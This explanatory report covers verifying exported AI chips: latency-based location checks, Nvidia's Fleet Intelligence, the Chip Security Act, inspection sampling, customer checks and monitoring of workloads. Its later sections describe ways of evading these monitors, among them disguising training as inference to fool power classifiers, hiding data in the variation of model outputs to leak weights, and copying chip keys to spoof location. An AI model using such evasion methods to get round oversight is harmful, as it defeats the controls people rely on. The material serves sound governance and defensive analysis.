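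Using several landmarks narrows down the chip's location, because each one puts the chip inside a circle and the chip has to be where the circles overlap. Checking a claimed address is easier than finding a chip that could be anywhere. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes a method that uses trigonometry to calculate how far the chip could be from its claimed location in each direction.

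Estimates of the method's accuracy differ. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the method, gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles (97 km) and describes that as enough for near-perfect results at the country level. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Both figures could be right, since one is a median and the other a best case. The accuracy a supplier needs depends on where the site is. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would need a reply within about 0.9 ms to rule out China, compared with 13 ms for the landmark in Singapore.

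Even at 32 km, the method can't distinguish between data centres in the same city. The buyer could move the 6,000 chips across town and they would still pass, even if the contract requires them to stay at the named site. A landmark inside the data centre could help, because a landmark very close to the chip can make the measurement very precise, according to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). The vendor would then have to make sure that nobody moved the landmark along with the chips. The same paper suggests that a suitably secure device could measure its own distance from the landmarks and report only that it is in a permitted area, which a buyer might prefer if it considers its exact location sensitive.

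Satellite positioning is more precise, but ordinary GPS signals are easy to fake. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* mentions more secure services, including the authenticated signals of Europe's Galileo system. These services would require a receiver, whereas the response-time method uses hardware that recent chips already have.

### Keys, firmware and landmarks

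The response time shows where the secret key is. If someone copied the key from a smuggled chip onto a computer in Malaysia, that computer could respond in place of the chip. The check is therefore only as reliable as the protection of the key, and CNAS warns that commercial chip security isn't usually designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip. A state that had smuggled thousands of chips might think extracting the keys was worth the effort. It would probably make less sense for a small reseller, who might have to extract the key from each chip separately.

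The chip also needs firmware (its built-in software) that handles the landmark's messages. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* quotes a former Intel firmware engineer who doesn't think adding this would be much work for Nvidia. Making the firmware secure is harder, because an attacker may be able to reinstall an older version with a known flaw unless the chip blocks this. Scher and Thiergart report that the H100 seems to have such "roll-back" protection but think it is probably not secure enough. If it isn't, reliable verification could require new chips, which would be a problem for the hypothetical buyer's vendor because its 6,000 H100s are already built.

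The landmarks cost little compared with a single large order of chips, even by the higher estimate below. According to AI Frontiers, earlier research suggests that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. Avellar puts the cost at under $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. The summary of IAPS's study gives a lower figure of under $1 million to set up a software-only system and maintain it for several years. The vendor has to keep the landmarks secure, since anyone who controls one can report false times.

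### How many chips an inspector has to check

The vendor can send messages to all 6,000 chips every day. People who visit the site will probably check only a sample, so they need to know how large it should be.

Let f be the fraction of listed chips that are missing and n the number that the inspector picks at random. Each pick has a 1 − f chance of being a chip that is still there. The chance that all n are there is (1 − f)^n, so the chance of finding at least one missing chip is:

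chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 5% are missing, 59 checks give a 95% chance of detection. If 1% are missing, it takes 299. The formula allows the inspector to pick the same chip twice, which makes little difference unless the sample is a large part of the total. Without repeats, the numbers for the buyer's 6,000 chips are:

| Missing chips | Share of the 6,000 | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
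|---|---|---|
| 758 (just over the US threshold of 12 million TPP) | 12.6% | 23 |
| 300 | 5% | 59 |
| 60 | 1% | 291 |
| 8 (one server) | 0.13% | 1,873 |
| 1 | 0.02% | 5,700 |

An inspector can therefore detect a large diversion in an afternoon, but would have to check almost a third of the chips to be fairly sure of noticing one missing server. For most purposes, overlooking one server is acceptable because its eight chips are of little use for large-scale AI work. The supplier should decide how many missing chips would matter and choose the sample size accordingly.

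These numbers hold only if the inspector draws the sample from the registry. If the inspector instead picks 59 chips from the racks, none of the missing chips can be in the sample. The buyer also must not know in advance which serial numbers the inspector will ask for.

Chips tend to go missing a whole server at a time, so checking more chips in the same server does little to improve the chance of detection. Suppose that 5% of the servers are gone. An inspector who looks up eight servers and counts the eight chips in each has checked 64 chips, more than the 59 in the table. But the chips in a server are all there or all gone, so this amounts to only eight checks, and the chance of detection is about 34%. To reach 95%, the inspector has to look up 59 servers, but needs to check only one chip in each.

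The formula also assumes that the inspector recognises a fake. If replicas replace the missing chips and the inspector spots only half of the ones picked, this effectively halves f. With 5% of the chips missing, 59 checks then give a 78% chance of detection instead of 95%, and getting back to 95% takes 119 checks. It may well be better to test fewer chips properly than to read the labels on more of them.

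Several small inspections can detect missing chips as well as one large one. If 1% of the chips are missing, one visit with 59 checks has a 45% chance of detecting it, and five such visits have about a 95% chance. This assumes the chips stay missing and the inspector draws a new sample each time. Even checking every chip would not have helped in the reported Malaysian case, because the smuggler shipped the chips out only after the inspection. Short notice and unpredictable return visits make this tactic harder.

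### Checks without a visit

Inspectors can also check the chips by video. Staff at the site can carry a camera while an inspector tells them where to go and which serial numbers to show, or fixed cameras can watch the racks permanently. Avellar considers both methods cheaper but less reliable than a visit, mainly because AI can now generate a convincing live video of a data centre that doesn't exist or no longer holds the chips. The inspector can make a live tour harder to fake by giving unexpected instructions, such as asking staff to hold up a code they have only just received. For fixed cameras, Avellar suggests using ones that sign their footage and placing each in view of another. Laser scanners, which nuclear inspectors use to detect movement around guarded items, could back up the cameras.

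Avellar also proposes that BIS pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to hand those chips to a shipping company, which would take them to an American embassy, consulate or trade office. Staff there would examine the chips, confirm their identity and return them. The short deadline makes it difficult to bring a chip back from another country in time.

Avellar argues that this would add only slightly to the replacements a data centre already makes. That seems too optimistic if the aim is to test one buyer thoroughly. The hypothetical buyer would replace about 27 chips in a normal year, but BIS would have to request 59 to have a 95% chance of detecting that 5% of the buyer's chips were missing. A few requests per buyer would be less of a burden, and could still deter smuggling if BIS sent them to many buyers.

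### When a chip doesn't answer

Daily checks of every chip will produce many failures, most of them with harmless causes. Suppose that on a typical day 1% of the buyer's 6,000 transferred chips are off for maintenance or have lost their connection. Then 60 chips won't respond, just as if they had been stolen. Chips under repair usually come back, so the vendor could wait a week and ask only about those that still don't respond. Waiting longer would leave fewer false alarms to investigate, but it would also allow a stolen chip to be moved further away.

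For those that remain, Avellar recommends progressively more expensive checks. The vendor might first ask for an explanation and a repair record, then ask for a video of the empty slot or failed chip, and finally send an inspector. Several chips that go silent together, especially whole servers, probably deserve a faster response than the same number scattered around the building.

Checking where chips are requires staff. An Atlantic Council article in favour of location checks says that traditional inspections have covered less than 1% of goods and that BIS had only one export-control officer for all of Southeast Asia. According to the article, automated checks would relieve the shortage, though BIS would have to monitor millions of data points a day and would need dedicated staff to respond to suspicious ones. Automation would probably save inspectors from visiting sites where nothing is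 wrong, but it would also give them more sites to ask about.

### What Nvidia has built

Independent researchers have tried the response-time method on H100s. Avellar describes the result as a rudimentary but successful prototype.

Nvidia's own version became public in December 2025. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described it as optional software that estimates a chip's location from delays in communicating with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia expected to offer it first for Blackwell chips and was exploring support for older ones. The article also reports that China's cybersecurity regulator had questioned Nvidia about whether such features could serve as backdoors, which Nvidia denied.

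The product, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. The customer installs a program on its servers that collects operating data and sends it to a cloud service run by Nvidia (TecnoAndroid, *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri*, 2026). According to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform*, Fleet Intelligence is free, its code is open for inspection, and it can read data from the servers but not change their settings.

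On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would make its Fleet Intelligence tool compulsory for "neoclouds", companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, outside the United States. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the tool already monitors more than 100,000 chips, and that Nvidia will continue to visit customers' sites after delivery. An executive at one of Nvidia's resellers in Malaysia told Martin that the new compliance measures were "another hurdle", but that his company would gladly adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval for chips.

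The figure of 100,000 comes from Nvidia, and according to Voltgrid News, nobody outside the company has checked it. Even if all of those chips were GB300s, which count as 3.8 H100-equivalents each by TPP, they would be only about 2.5% of the world stock that Epoch AI estimated for January 2026. TecnoAndroid points out that the number of chips covered doesn't show how well the tool detects diversion. Nvidia hasn't explained how it will verify locations during audits. Voltgrid News adds that Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers, or what happens to a company that refuses.

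The tool would also be of limited use for the hypothetical buyer's H100s. Fleet Intelligence works on the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but Converge Digest reports that it supports attestation only on Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin. So Nvidia would receive data from the buyer's 6,000 chips without the signed proof of identity that makes the response-time check hard to fake. The same applies to the H200s that BIS has been willing to license for China. If the buyer is a weather service or hospital group that runs its own chips, it isn't a neocloud, so the vendor would have to write the requirement into the contract.

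### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some kind of check on all exported advanced AI chips. Members introduced the Chip Security Act in both chambers in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*.

The measure was close to becoming law in early December 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, and that the last lawmaker whose consent they needed agreed on 3 December. The final text was not yet public, but Eastland's sources said it had changed little. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, which Congress has done every year for half a century. Reports about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that the US is investigating for smuggling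 Nvidia chips to China, had increased support for tougher controls. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the main terms of the committee's version:

- Within one year of enactment, the Commerce Department must require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. It has to allow "reliable verification" of whether the chips have gone to a country of concern.
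- Within the same year, the department must issue a rule on telling BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip hasn't been diverted, or when there is evidence of tampering. The rule has to allow reasonable time for checks and repairs.
- The department has two years to assess stronger mechanisms, and may then take up to two more to require them.
- The department may keep a record of the location and end user of every exported chip, but doesn't have to.

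If the bill became law in December 2026, the basic requirement could start as late as December 2027, and stronger mechanisms as late as December 2030.

The bill doesn't prescribe a technology. A draft from July 2025, *US House of Representatives' Draft ANS for Chip Security Act (2025)*, listed periodic on-site audits or inventories, certification by American companies that keep secure control of their chips, location checks using landmark servers, and other methods that the department approves. It included audits partly because chips in data centres with no outside connection can't respond to a landmark server. According to ZDNet Korea, companies can also count existing business practices as a mechanism, and the department can waive some of the rules if they would harm American competitiveness. The bill's effect will depend heavily on which methods the department accepts, since an annual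 inventory by the owner is much weaker evidence than a daily signed reply from the chip.

### Objections to the Act and replies

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him otherwise. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports his account of their reaction, "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to requests for comment, so this is one supporter's recollection. But Nvidia's decision two weeks later to require its own location tool makes it hard to maintain that tracking is infeasible. The criticism that it is untested is fairer, at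 least regarding how well it works against a determined smuggler.

Nvidia has also argued that the problem is small. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that in October the company called the known diversion "a drop in the ocean" beside the capacity China already has. The Atlantic Council article cites an estimate that smugglers brought 140,000 high-performance chips into China in 2024. That would be a small share of the world's stock, but it is 23 times as many as the hypothetical buyer's 6,000. Nvidia was referring to diversion that authorities and journalists had found, while the estimate is meant to include what they missed. Better location checks would help to show which account is more accurate.

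Other objections concern foreign customers' trust. In Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, the industry group ITI warned that allies already worry about the privacy and security of American technology. It especially objected to a version of the bill that mentioned possible "workload verification methods", which might mean reporting to the US government on what customers compute. Supporters reply that location checks don't reveal what a chip is doing. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* adds that the bill's text can't be read as requiring a kill switch or any other mechanism that would hinder a chip's operation. This answers the complaint about backdoors quite well, but it does less to address ITI's concern about workloads, because the department could still consider stronger mechanisms later.

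Some people think the bill is too weak. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that it calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be random, so owners could have time to prepare. The sampling results above support this objection, since they apply only when the owner can't predict the check. Infobae notes that the bill would let officials locate a diverted chip but not switch it off. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 requiring advanced chips to verify a licence before connecting. That would give suppliers more control and presumably make foreign customers' objections much stronger.

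### What a chip's presence doesn't show

If all 6,000 transferred chips respond every day for a year, and every inspection finds the right chips in the right racks, the vendor can be confident that nobody has smuggled them away. But it still can't tell from these checks whether the chips are being used. A chip can sign a message while otherwise idle, and the buyer may have ordered more chips than it needs, perhaps to resell the extras later or keep them in reserve.

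The checks also can't identify who is using the chips. If the buyer rents 800 of them to a Chinese company, enough to need a US licence, the response times stay the same. The checks would also miss new cables connecting the transferred chips to the buyer's other 10,000 H100-equivalents for a joint training run, because the cables don't change the chips' distance to Singapore. An inspector in the room might notice them.

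Besides location, Fleet Intelligence collects data on power, temperature and network activity, according to Converge Digest. Nvidia could probably use these data to tell a busy chip from an idle one. To know what a busy chip is computing, the vendor would still need evidence about the customer and the job.

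## Confirming who uses the transferred compute and for what

How much a vendor can learn about customers and jobs depends mainly on who holds the hardware. A cloud vendor that keeps the chips in its own data centre creates every account, meters chip-hours for billing, and carries the traffic over its own network. GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* bases its proposals for regulating cloud access on these abilities and the provider's power to cut off a customer.

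The vendor sold the 6,000 chips to the hypothetical buyer, so the vendor has none of this. It learns how the chips are used only from the buyer's reports, data sent by the chips and inspectors' findings. The buyer controls the machines that produce most of that evidence.

Even a cloud vendor sees only an account name and a stream of data, often encrypted, and the account holder may be working for someone else. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites reports that users linked to China reached cloud services through intermediaries in permissive jurisdictions. The vendor's bills record how long the chips ran but not what they computed.

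### Checking who the customer is

In a know-your-customer (KYC) check, a provider looks into who a customer is, who owns it and what it will use the service for. US export rules already give suppliers strong reasons to run these checks. For the transferred chips, the vendor has to check the buyer, and the buyer has to check everyone it lets use them.

Suppose a company registered in Singapore wants to rent 700 of the chips, and its filings name a holding company in the British Virgin Islands as the majority owner. A checker who stops there will find nothing wrong, but may learn by looking one level higher that a Chinese group owns the holding company, which makes the applicant a restricted company under the US rules. Avellar recommends software that searches corporate filings and other public information for such links. It works as a screen before a sale, but a customer can change owners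 the week after it passes, and Avellar doesn't think the software can serve as ongoing monitoring.

Smugglers have often exploited shallow checks. According to CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), most of the Chinese chip sellers whom journalists interviewed worked with several distributors and used shell companies overseas, so each distributor may see only a modest order from an unfamiliar company.

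Resold capacity causes a similar problem. If the Singapore company is a cloud reseller, the 700 chips may serve forty customers whose names the buyer doesn't know. The buyer can ban resale, or it can require the reseller to make the same checks and hand over the results. Researchers at two think tanks proposed extra steps for chip exporters, including verifying addresses, banning resale by contract, asking how and where customers plan to use the chips, and auditing distributors' sales data (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). BIS would periodically review old KYC files to see whether companies had done the work.

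A checker who examines the buyer's files could ask for these records:

| Record | What to compare it with | Sign of a weak check |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership chart | Filings for every company up to the ultimate parent | The chart stops at the first holding company |
| Business address | An independent directory, or a visit | The address belongs to an agent that registers companies |
| Declared use | The customer's staff, products and order size | "AI research" is the whole answer for 700 chips |
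| Payments | The name on the account | An unrelated company pays |
| A reseller's customer list | Log-in records and chip-hours | The listed customers account for only part of the hours |
| Refusals and repeat checks | The number of applicants | The buyer has never refused anyone or updated a file |

Any one of these signs can have an innocent explanation, but a file whose answers all came from the customer is harder to excuse, because it suggests that nobody checked them.

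The declared use deserves particular attention because public information can sometimes contradict it. Baker and colleagues give the example of a major AI company that claims to spend $1 billion on weather simulations. The hypothetical buyer's weather service is a more plausible user, but it should still be able to show forecasts that justify its share of the chips.

Someone has to read these files, and BIS is short of staff. IAPS's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* proposes that BIS accredit private auditors. IAPS estimates, with high uncertainty, that three full-time staff could start the programme in two to five months and that six to 14 could run it.

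### Orders split across providers

A restricted company that wants 5,000 H100s could rent 500 from each of ten providers, under ten names. Each order would be below the US threshold of about 757 H100s. If the hypothetical buyer is one of the ten providers, a careful check might reveal that its own customer is a front, but it won't reveal the other nine rentals.

One response is to lower the threshold. Tang and Tran report that several experts think monitoring thresholds might have to be ten times lower if someone could split a sensitive job across roughly ten clusters. With 6,000 transferred chips, at most seven customers could exceed a threshold of 757 chips at the same time. Lowering the threshold to 76 chips would raise that maximum to 78 customers.

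Another option is to compare accounts for shared payment details, log-ins at the same times or software that coordinates jobs in the same way. This would probably catch more splitting than a lower threshold alone, but providers would have to collect more data about all their customers. Tang and Tran warn that the burden would fall mainly on lawful users such as academics and start-ups. Comparing accounts also requires competing providers to share customer data, which a vendor can't arrange through its contract with one buyer.

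### Declarations and signed logs

An identity check can't show what an approved customer does after logging in. To find out, a checker usually starts with the buyer's declaration of each job, when it ran, and the chips, code and data it used. The checker then tests the declaration against other evidence.

At this stage, the buyer can submit a hash of its code and data instead of revealing them. A hash is a short fingerprint that anyone can calculate from a file but can't turn back into the file. If the buyer alters the file later, the hash no longer matches. Submitting hashes daily would therefore commit the buyer to its account of the jobs before it knew which ones the checker would test.

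If the buyer's own software writes the usage log, the checker is still relying on the buyer's word. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that the chips make the record instead. Much of the later work on verifying AI training starts from this design:

1. At random moments, the chip's firmware briefly pauses the job and copies the part of the model in the chip's memory.
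2. The firmware calculates a hash of this snapshot. It stores the hash on the chip, or signs it and sends it to a server that the inspector trusts.
3. The owner keeps the snapshot itself, along with a "training transcript" containing the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
4. An inspector picks chips at random, confirms their serial numbers, looks for tampering and reads the hashes.
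5. For each hash, the owner has to produce a transcript of a training run that leads to that snapshot.

The snapshots have to come at random times because the owner could otherwise swap in a harmless model just before each one. They can also be infrequent. Shavit's examples assume one per chip every ten days on average. Suppose 600 of the 6,000 transferred chips spend 30 days on a forbidden run. Each of the 600 has a 1 − e^(−0.1 × 30), or 95%, chance of taking at least one snapshot during the run. An inspector who checks one of the 6,000 chips at random then has a 9.5% chance of finding evidence, and checking 24 gives a 90% chance. If the run lasts only five days, each chip's chance of taking a snapshot falls to 39%, and the inspector has to check 58 chips for the same 90% chance.

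Shavit acknowledges that this design has unsolved problems, and one of them directly affects the hypothetical buyer. AI chips also run work such as climate models, which have no trained weights to copy, and there is no simple way for the firmware to distinguish this work from AI work. Some chips would therefore need an exemption, and the guarantee would cover only the chips that the owner lets the inspector monitor. If half of the transferred chips ran conventional weather forecasts, the inspector would need another method for that half.

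The checker also has to know that the chip runs the logging firmware. Attestation, in which the chip signs a statement about the firmware it has loaded, can help. In a more ambitious version, the chip would sign a certificate for each result, stating which code and data produced it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes similar "receipts" from a separate secure processor. Developers have released a limited open-source version of workload certificates, according to Baker and colleagues, but preventing the owner from leaving some out is harder.

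On-chip methods could eventually be the most precise, and they could keep the buyer's code and data confidential. Their weakness is the chip's own security. Researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and hardware trust technologies in 2024, according to an Intel count cited by Baker and colleagues. Manufacturers often can't repair such flaws in finished chips, and replacing the buyer's 6,000 H100s would cost $180 million at the $30,000 per chip that Baker and colleagues use.

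### Network taps

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. A tap between individual chips would show almost everything about a job, but Baker and colleagues say engineers would first have to redesign some of the fastest and most proprietary parts of the hardware. Taps between servers are easier to build, but at 100 gigabytes a second, one tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could keep only random samples. The buyer would also have to share encryption keys or leave the traffic unencrypted. Even then, nobody has worked out how to show from the samples that a cluster ran only the declared program.

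*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes tapping only the links between a cluster and the outside world. A device hashes everything that enters or leaves and gives the checker only the hashes, while the owner stores the data. The checker later picks some hashes at random, and the owner must show, inside a secure facility, that declared jobs produced the matching data. An optical splitter gives the owner a copy of everything sent to the checker, so the owner can confirm that no secrets leak out with the hashes.

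The sampling formula is the same as for missing chips. If the owner misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 random challenges would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

A language model's answers vary slightly from run to run, and an operator could still get data out unnoticed by hiding it in that variation. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could be hidden this way when the checker re-runs the answers. At their assumed 2,000 tokens a second per chip, the 6,000 transferred chips could leak 1.2 megabits a second. Copying out a 1.3-terabyte model at that rate would take about 100 days, compared with 18 minutes over an open 10 Gbps line. Making the answers exactly repeatable would remove most of this leak.

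Nobody has yet built the full device. Its designers expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The device is meant to stop the results of a hidden job from leaving, so it wouldn't by itself prevent the job from running.

### Classifying work by power and traffic

Training and inference use a chip differently. In each training step, the chip runs data through the model, works backwards to calculate corrections, and then updates the model's parameters. The chip's power draw dips briefly during the update, which depends mostly on memory speed. Inference only involves running data through the model.

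Chips also tend to work in step during training. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites an earlier study in which servers had about 3% of their rated power to spare during training, compared with 21% during inference. The traffic also differs, because chips don't exchange gradients during inference.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

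They also tried four ways of disguising training as inference, which cut training speed by 28% to 69%. They tested each disguise on a classifier trained with examples of the other three. The classifier caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises. Under the hardest one, which hid small updates among ordinary inference, it caught 48% to 88%, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the dip in power raised this to at least 98%.

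The chip's own sensors give similar results without a probe. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested this approach on 93 training jobs, 59 of them disguised, along with 40 inference jobs and 19 others. Gargiulo and Kulp report that it was 98.2% accurate on average against disguises and 42.6% accurate in the worst case. But the owner's software reads those sensors and could send false or old readings. The sensors may not be very accurate either. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) notes that Nvidia publishes no accuracy figure for the energy counter on the A100's processor.

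Rahman and Tajdari also mention an alternative method that identifies inference jobs from detailed performance counters with 87% to 93% accuracy. It adds 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time, so a one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours. A checker could use it only on small samples.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead trained a monitor to recognize permitted work on one H200 and raise an alarm at anything else, so it needed no examples of cheating. It detected all 188 episodes of training that alternated with declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

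One false alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably. But if the same rate held across the hypothetical buyer's 6,000 chips, the vendor would get about 16,000 false alarms a day. It would have to limit its investigations to patterns that lasted for hours or affected many chips at once, so it might miss brief misuse.

The monitor also depends on an honest calibration recording of permitted work. Kimpson found that leaving out one kind of permitted work could cause constant false alarms, which made the mistake obvious. In another set-up, the same omission made the monitor miss all hidden training without warning, though a test with known training exposed the failure. When about 90 seconds of training got into a half-hour recording, the monitor missed one kind of hidden training completely. The test didn't expose this failure because the monitor still recognised ordinary training. Inspectors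 should therefore control what runs while they make the recordings.

These are good results for such a new method, but both probe experiments used a single chip, and Kimpson's model had only 168 million parameters. Kimpson also didn't test an operator who adapts a disguise to the monitor being used. Before these experiments, Scher and Thiergart expected that classifying workloads by their power use would be difficult against a well-resourced state. The experiments justify more optimism about single chips, but not yet about a state running thousands of them.

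A more basic problem is that the hypothetical vendor's conditions allow training, and training a missile model would probably draw power in much the same way as training a weather model with the same design. The method would be more useful if the contract allowed only inference on the transferred chips, or if the vendor wanted to confirm that supposedly idle chips were idle.

Power readings expose less than the code or data would, but Gargiulo and Kulp point out that attackers have used physical signals from chips to recover models' structure and weights. The buyer might reasonably want the same confidentiality terms for power readings as for its job logs.

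### Re-running part of a job

A checker can test a declaration more directly by repeating some of the work. For a training run, the buyer saves the model at regular intervals. The checker picks an interval at random, starts from the saved model, runs the declared code on the declared data, and checks whether the result is close to the next saved version. Shavit uses this method to test the transcripts behind the chips' snapshots. According to Baker and colleagues, it would also work for many physics simulations, and for inference the checker could rerun a sample of prompts.

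Suppose a declared job used 2,000 chips for 60 days, or 2.88 million chip-hours, and the buyer saved the model every hour. If 5% of the hourly records were false, checking 59 at random would give a 95% chance of including at least one false record. Each check repeats one hour of the job, so 59 checks take 118,000 chip-hours, about 4% of the original total. A checking cluster of 256 chips could do this in 19 days if the model fits on it.

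Even if a record reproduces, the buyer might have constructed it without running the job, or joined records from several real jobs. Random checks would probably miss the few joins, so the checker also needs a test that takes little compute and can be run on every interval. Baker and colleagues suggest further safeguards, including a random starting point and data order that the buyer can't choose. The checker can also test whether each saved model has memorised data from the latest stretch of training. Researchers have done only limited testing of these defences, and a random data order doesn't work for reinforcement learning because the data don't exist in advance.

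Even honest jobs don't always repeat exactly, since chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. For inference, Baker and colleagues think the parties can remove this variation with fixed random seeds, fixed batches of prompts and integer arithmetic. Cankaya and colleagues say DeepSeek released software in 2026 for exactly repeatable inference, supposedly with little loss of speed. Training is harder to repeat exactly, so the checker has to allow some difference, and a dishonest buyer can try to stay within it.

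Re-running exposes more of the buyer's secrets than the other methods, because the checking cluster needs the actual code, data and model. Baker and colleagues propose a room that both sides guard. The checker supplies and protects the computers, while the buyer controls what information leaves, which could be as little as "pass" or "fail". The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) suggests that verification of this kind could be possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort, which includes building the shared data centre.

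After a successful re-run, the checker knows what the job was but still has to decide whether it was allowed. Simulating the airflow around a missile uses much the same code as simulating it around an aircraft, so someone may have to look at the inputs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests letting the checker's representative examine the data in a controlled room, under supervision, and leave with only what they can remember. Even that may reveal too much about a sensitive military or commercial project.

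### An account of the chip-hours

All this evidence can go into one compute account. The checker starts with the chip-hours available and subtracts those for which there is an explanation:

unexplained hours = available − offline − idle − declared and checked

For the hypothetical buyer, a 30-day account might look like this:

| Entry | Chip-hours | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Available: 6,000 chips × 720 hours | 4,320,000 | Registry and location checks |
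| Offline or under repair | 43,000 | Repair records, power meters |
| Idle | 350,000 | Power meters |
| Weather forecasts | 1,600,000 | Job logs, re-run samples |
| Training a medical-imaging model | 1,300,000 | Transcript, re-run samples |
| Rented to approved customers | 800,000 | Accounts, bills, job declarations |
| Unexplained | 227,000 | None |

The last line is about 5% of the total, equivalent to 315 chips working all month. At the 4×10^14 useful operations per second per chip assumed earlier, they would perform 3.3×10^23 operations, slightly more than it took to train GPT-3, OpenAI's large 2020 model, by Shavit's figures.

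Whether it is acceptable for 5% of the chip-hours to be unexplained depends on the condition. It hardly matters for a cap of 10^26 operations, because the buyer would need about 25 years to reach the cap at this rate. But it is far too much for a ban on missile work. The further training that turned Covenant-72B into a chat assistant would take about 4,400 chip-hours at this speed, so the buyer could run a job of that size 50 times in the unexplained hours.

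The account is also less exact than it looks. Electricity meters can show fairly well whether a server was busy, but not how much useful work it did. Baker and colleagues report that chips can run at anything from below 1% to around 90% of their theoretical speed. To stop a buyer from exaggerating the time its jobs needed, they suggest calculating how long an efficient operator would have taken:

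hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × achievable share of peak)

The medical-imaging job took 1.3 million chip-hours and about 1.9×10^24 operations. If the checker believes a good engineer could have run it 20% faster, the job accounts for only 1.08 million chip-hours, and the unexplained total nearly doubles to about 444,000. The buyer may have used the difference for something else, or its engineers may just be less skilled. Baker and colleagues suggest helping honest owners improve their efficiency, which is sensible but may be awkward if the help comes from a foreign government.

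The checker could instead estimate operations from power use, or compare each chip's power pattern with the declared job. Power use also depends on temperature, memory traffic and the type of calculation, so neither method removes the uncertainty. A supplier should probably agree in advance on a monthly margin and a smaller yearly one. Otherwise a buyer could accumulate 2.7 million unexplained chip-hours in a year by staying just inside the monthly margin.

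### Where the item scope weakens these checks

The account can balance even if the transferred chips take part in a joint run with the buyer's other machines, because it leaves out those machines' hours. Re-running the transferred chips' work reveals more. The checker can't reproduce it without the updates that arrived from outside, so the buyer has to admit receiving them. If the contract bans outside updates, that admission proves a breach. If it allows them, the checker can confirm that the chips applied each update correctly but not how the other machines produced it.

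Models trained elsewhere are harder to check. The buyer could train a missile model on its own chips and copy it to the transferred ones to answer questions. The power readings would correctly indicate inference, the hours would balance, and a re-run would reproduce the answers. The checker would have to examine the model or the questions to discover the breach. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring a declared training history for any model in large-scale use. The buyer could supply one, but the checker would have no snapshots from the buyer's own chips to compare it with. Cankaya and colleagues' device wouldn't solve this either, since it records incoming data without limiting what the owner can hide in it.

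Many of the records about the transferred chips may be on other machines. For example, suppose all jobs reach the chips through a log-in server that the vendor didn't supply. The transferred hardware might list every job under one account called "platform", with the customers' names stored only on the log-in server. An inspector allowed to examine only transferred hardware couldn't see those names. The contract should therefore cover records about the transferred chips wherever the buyer keeps them, and require the buyer to provide hashes of those records every day. The hashes would reveal later changes to the records, but not customers the buyer never recorded. The contract could also require a separate log-in server for the transferred chips.

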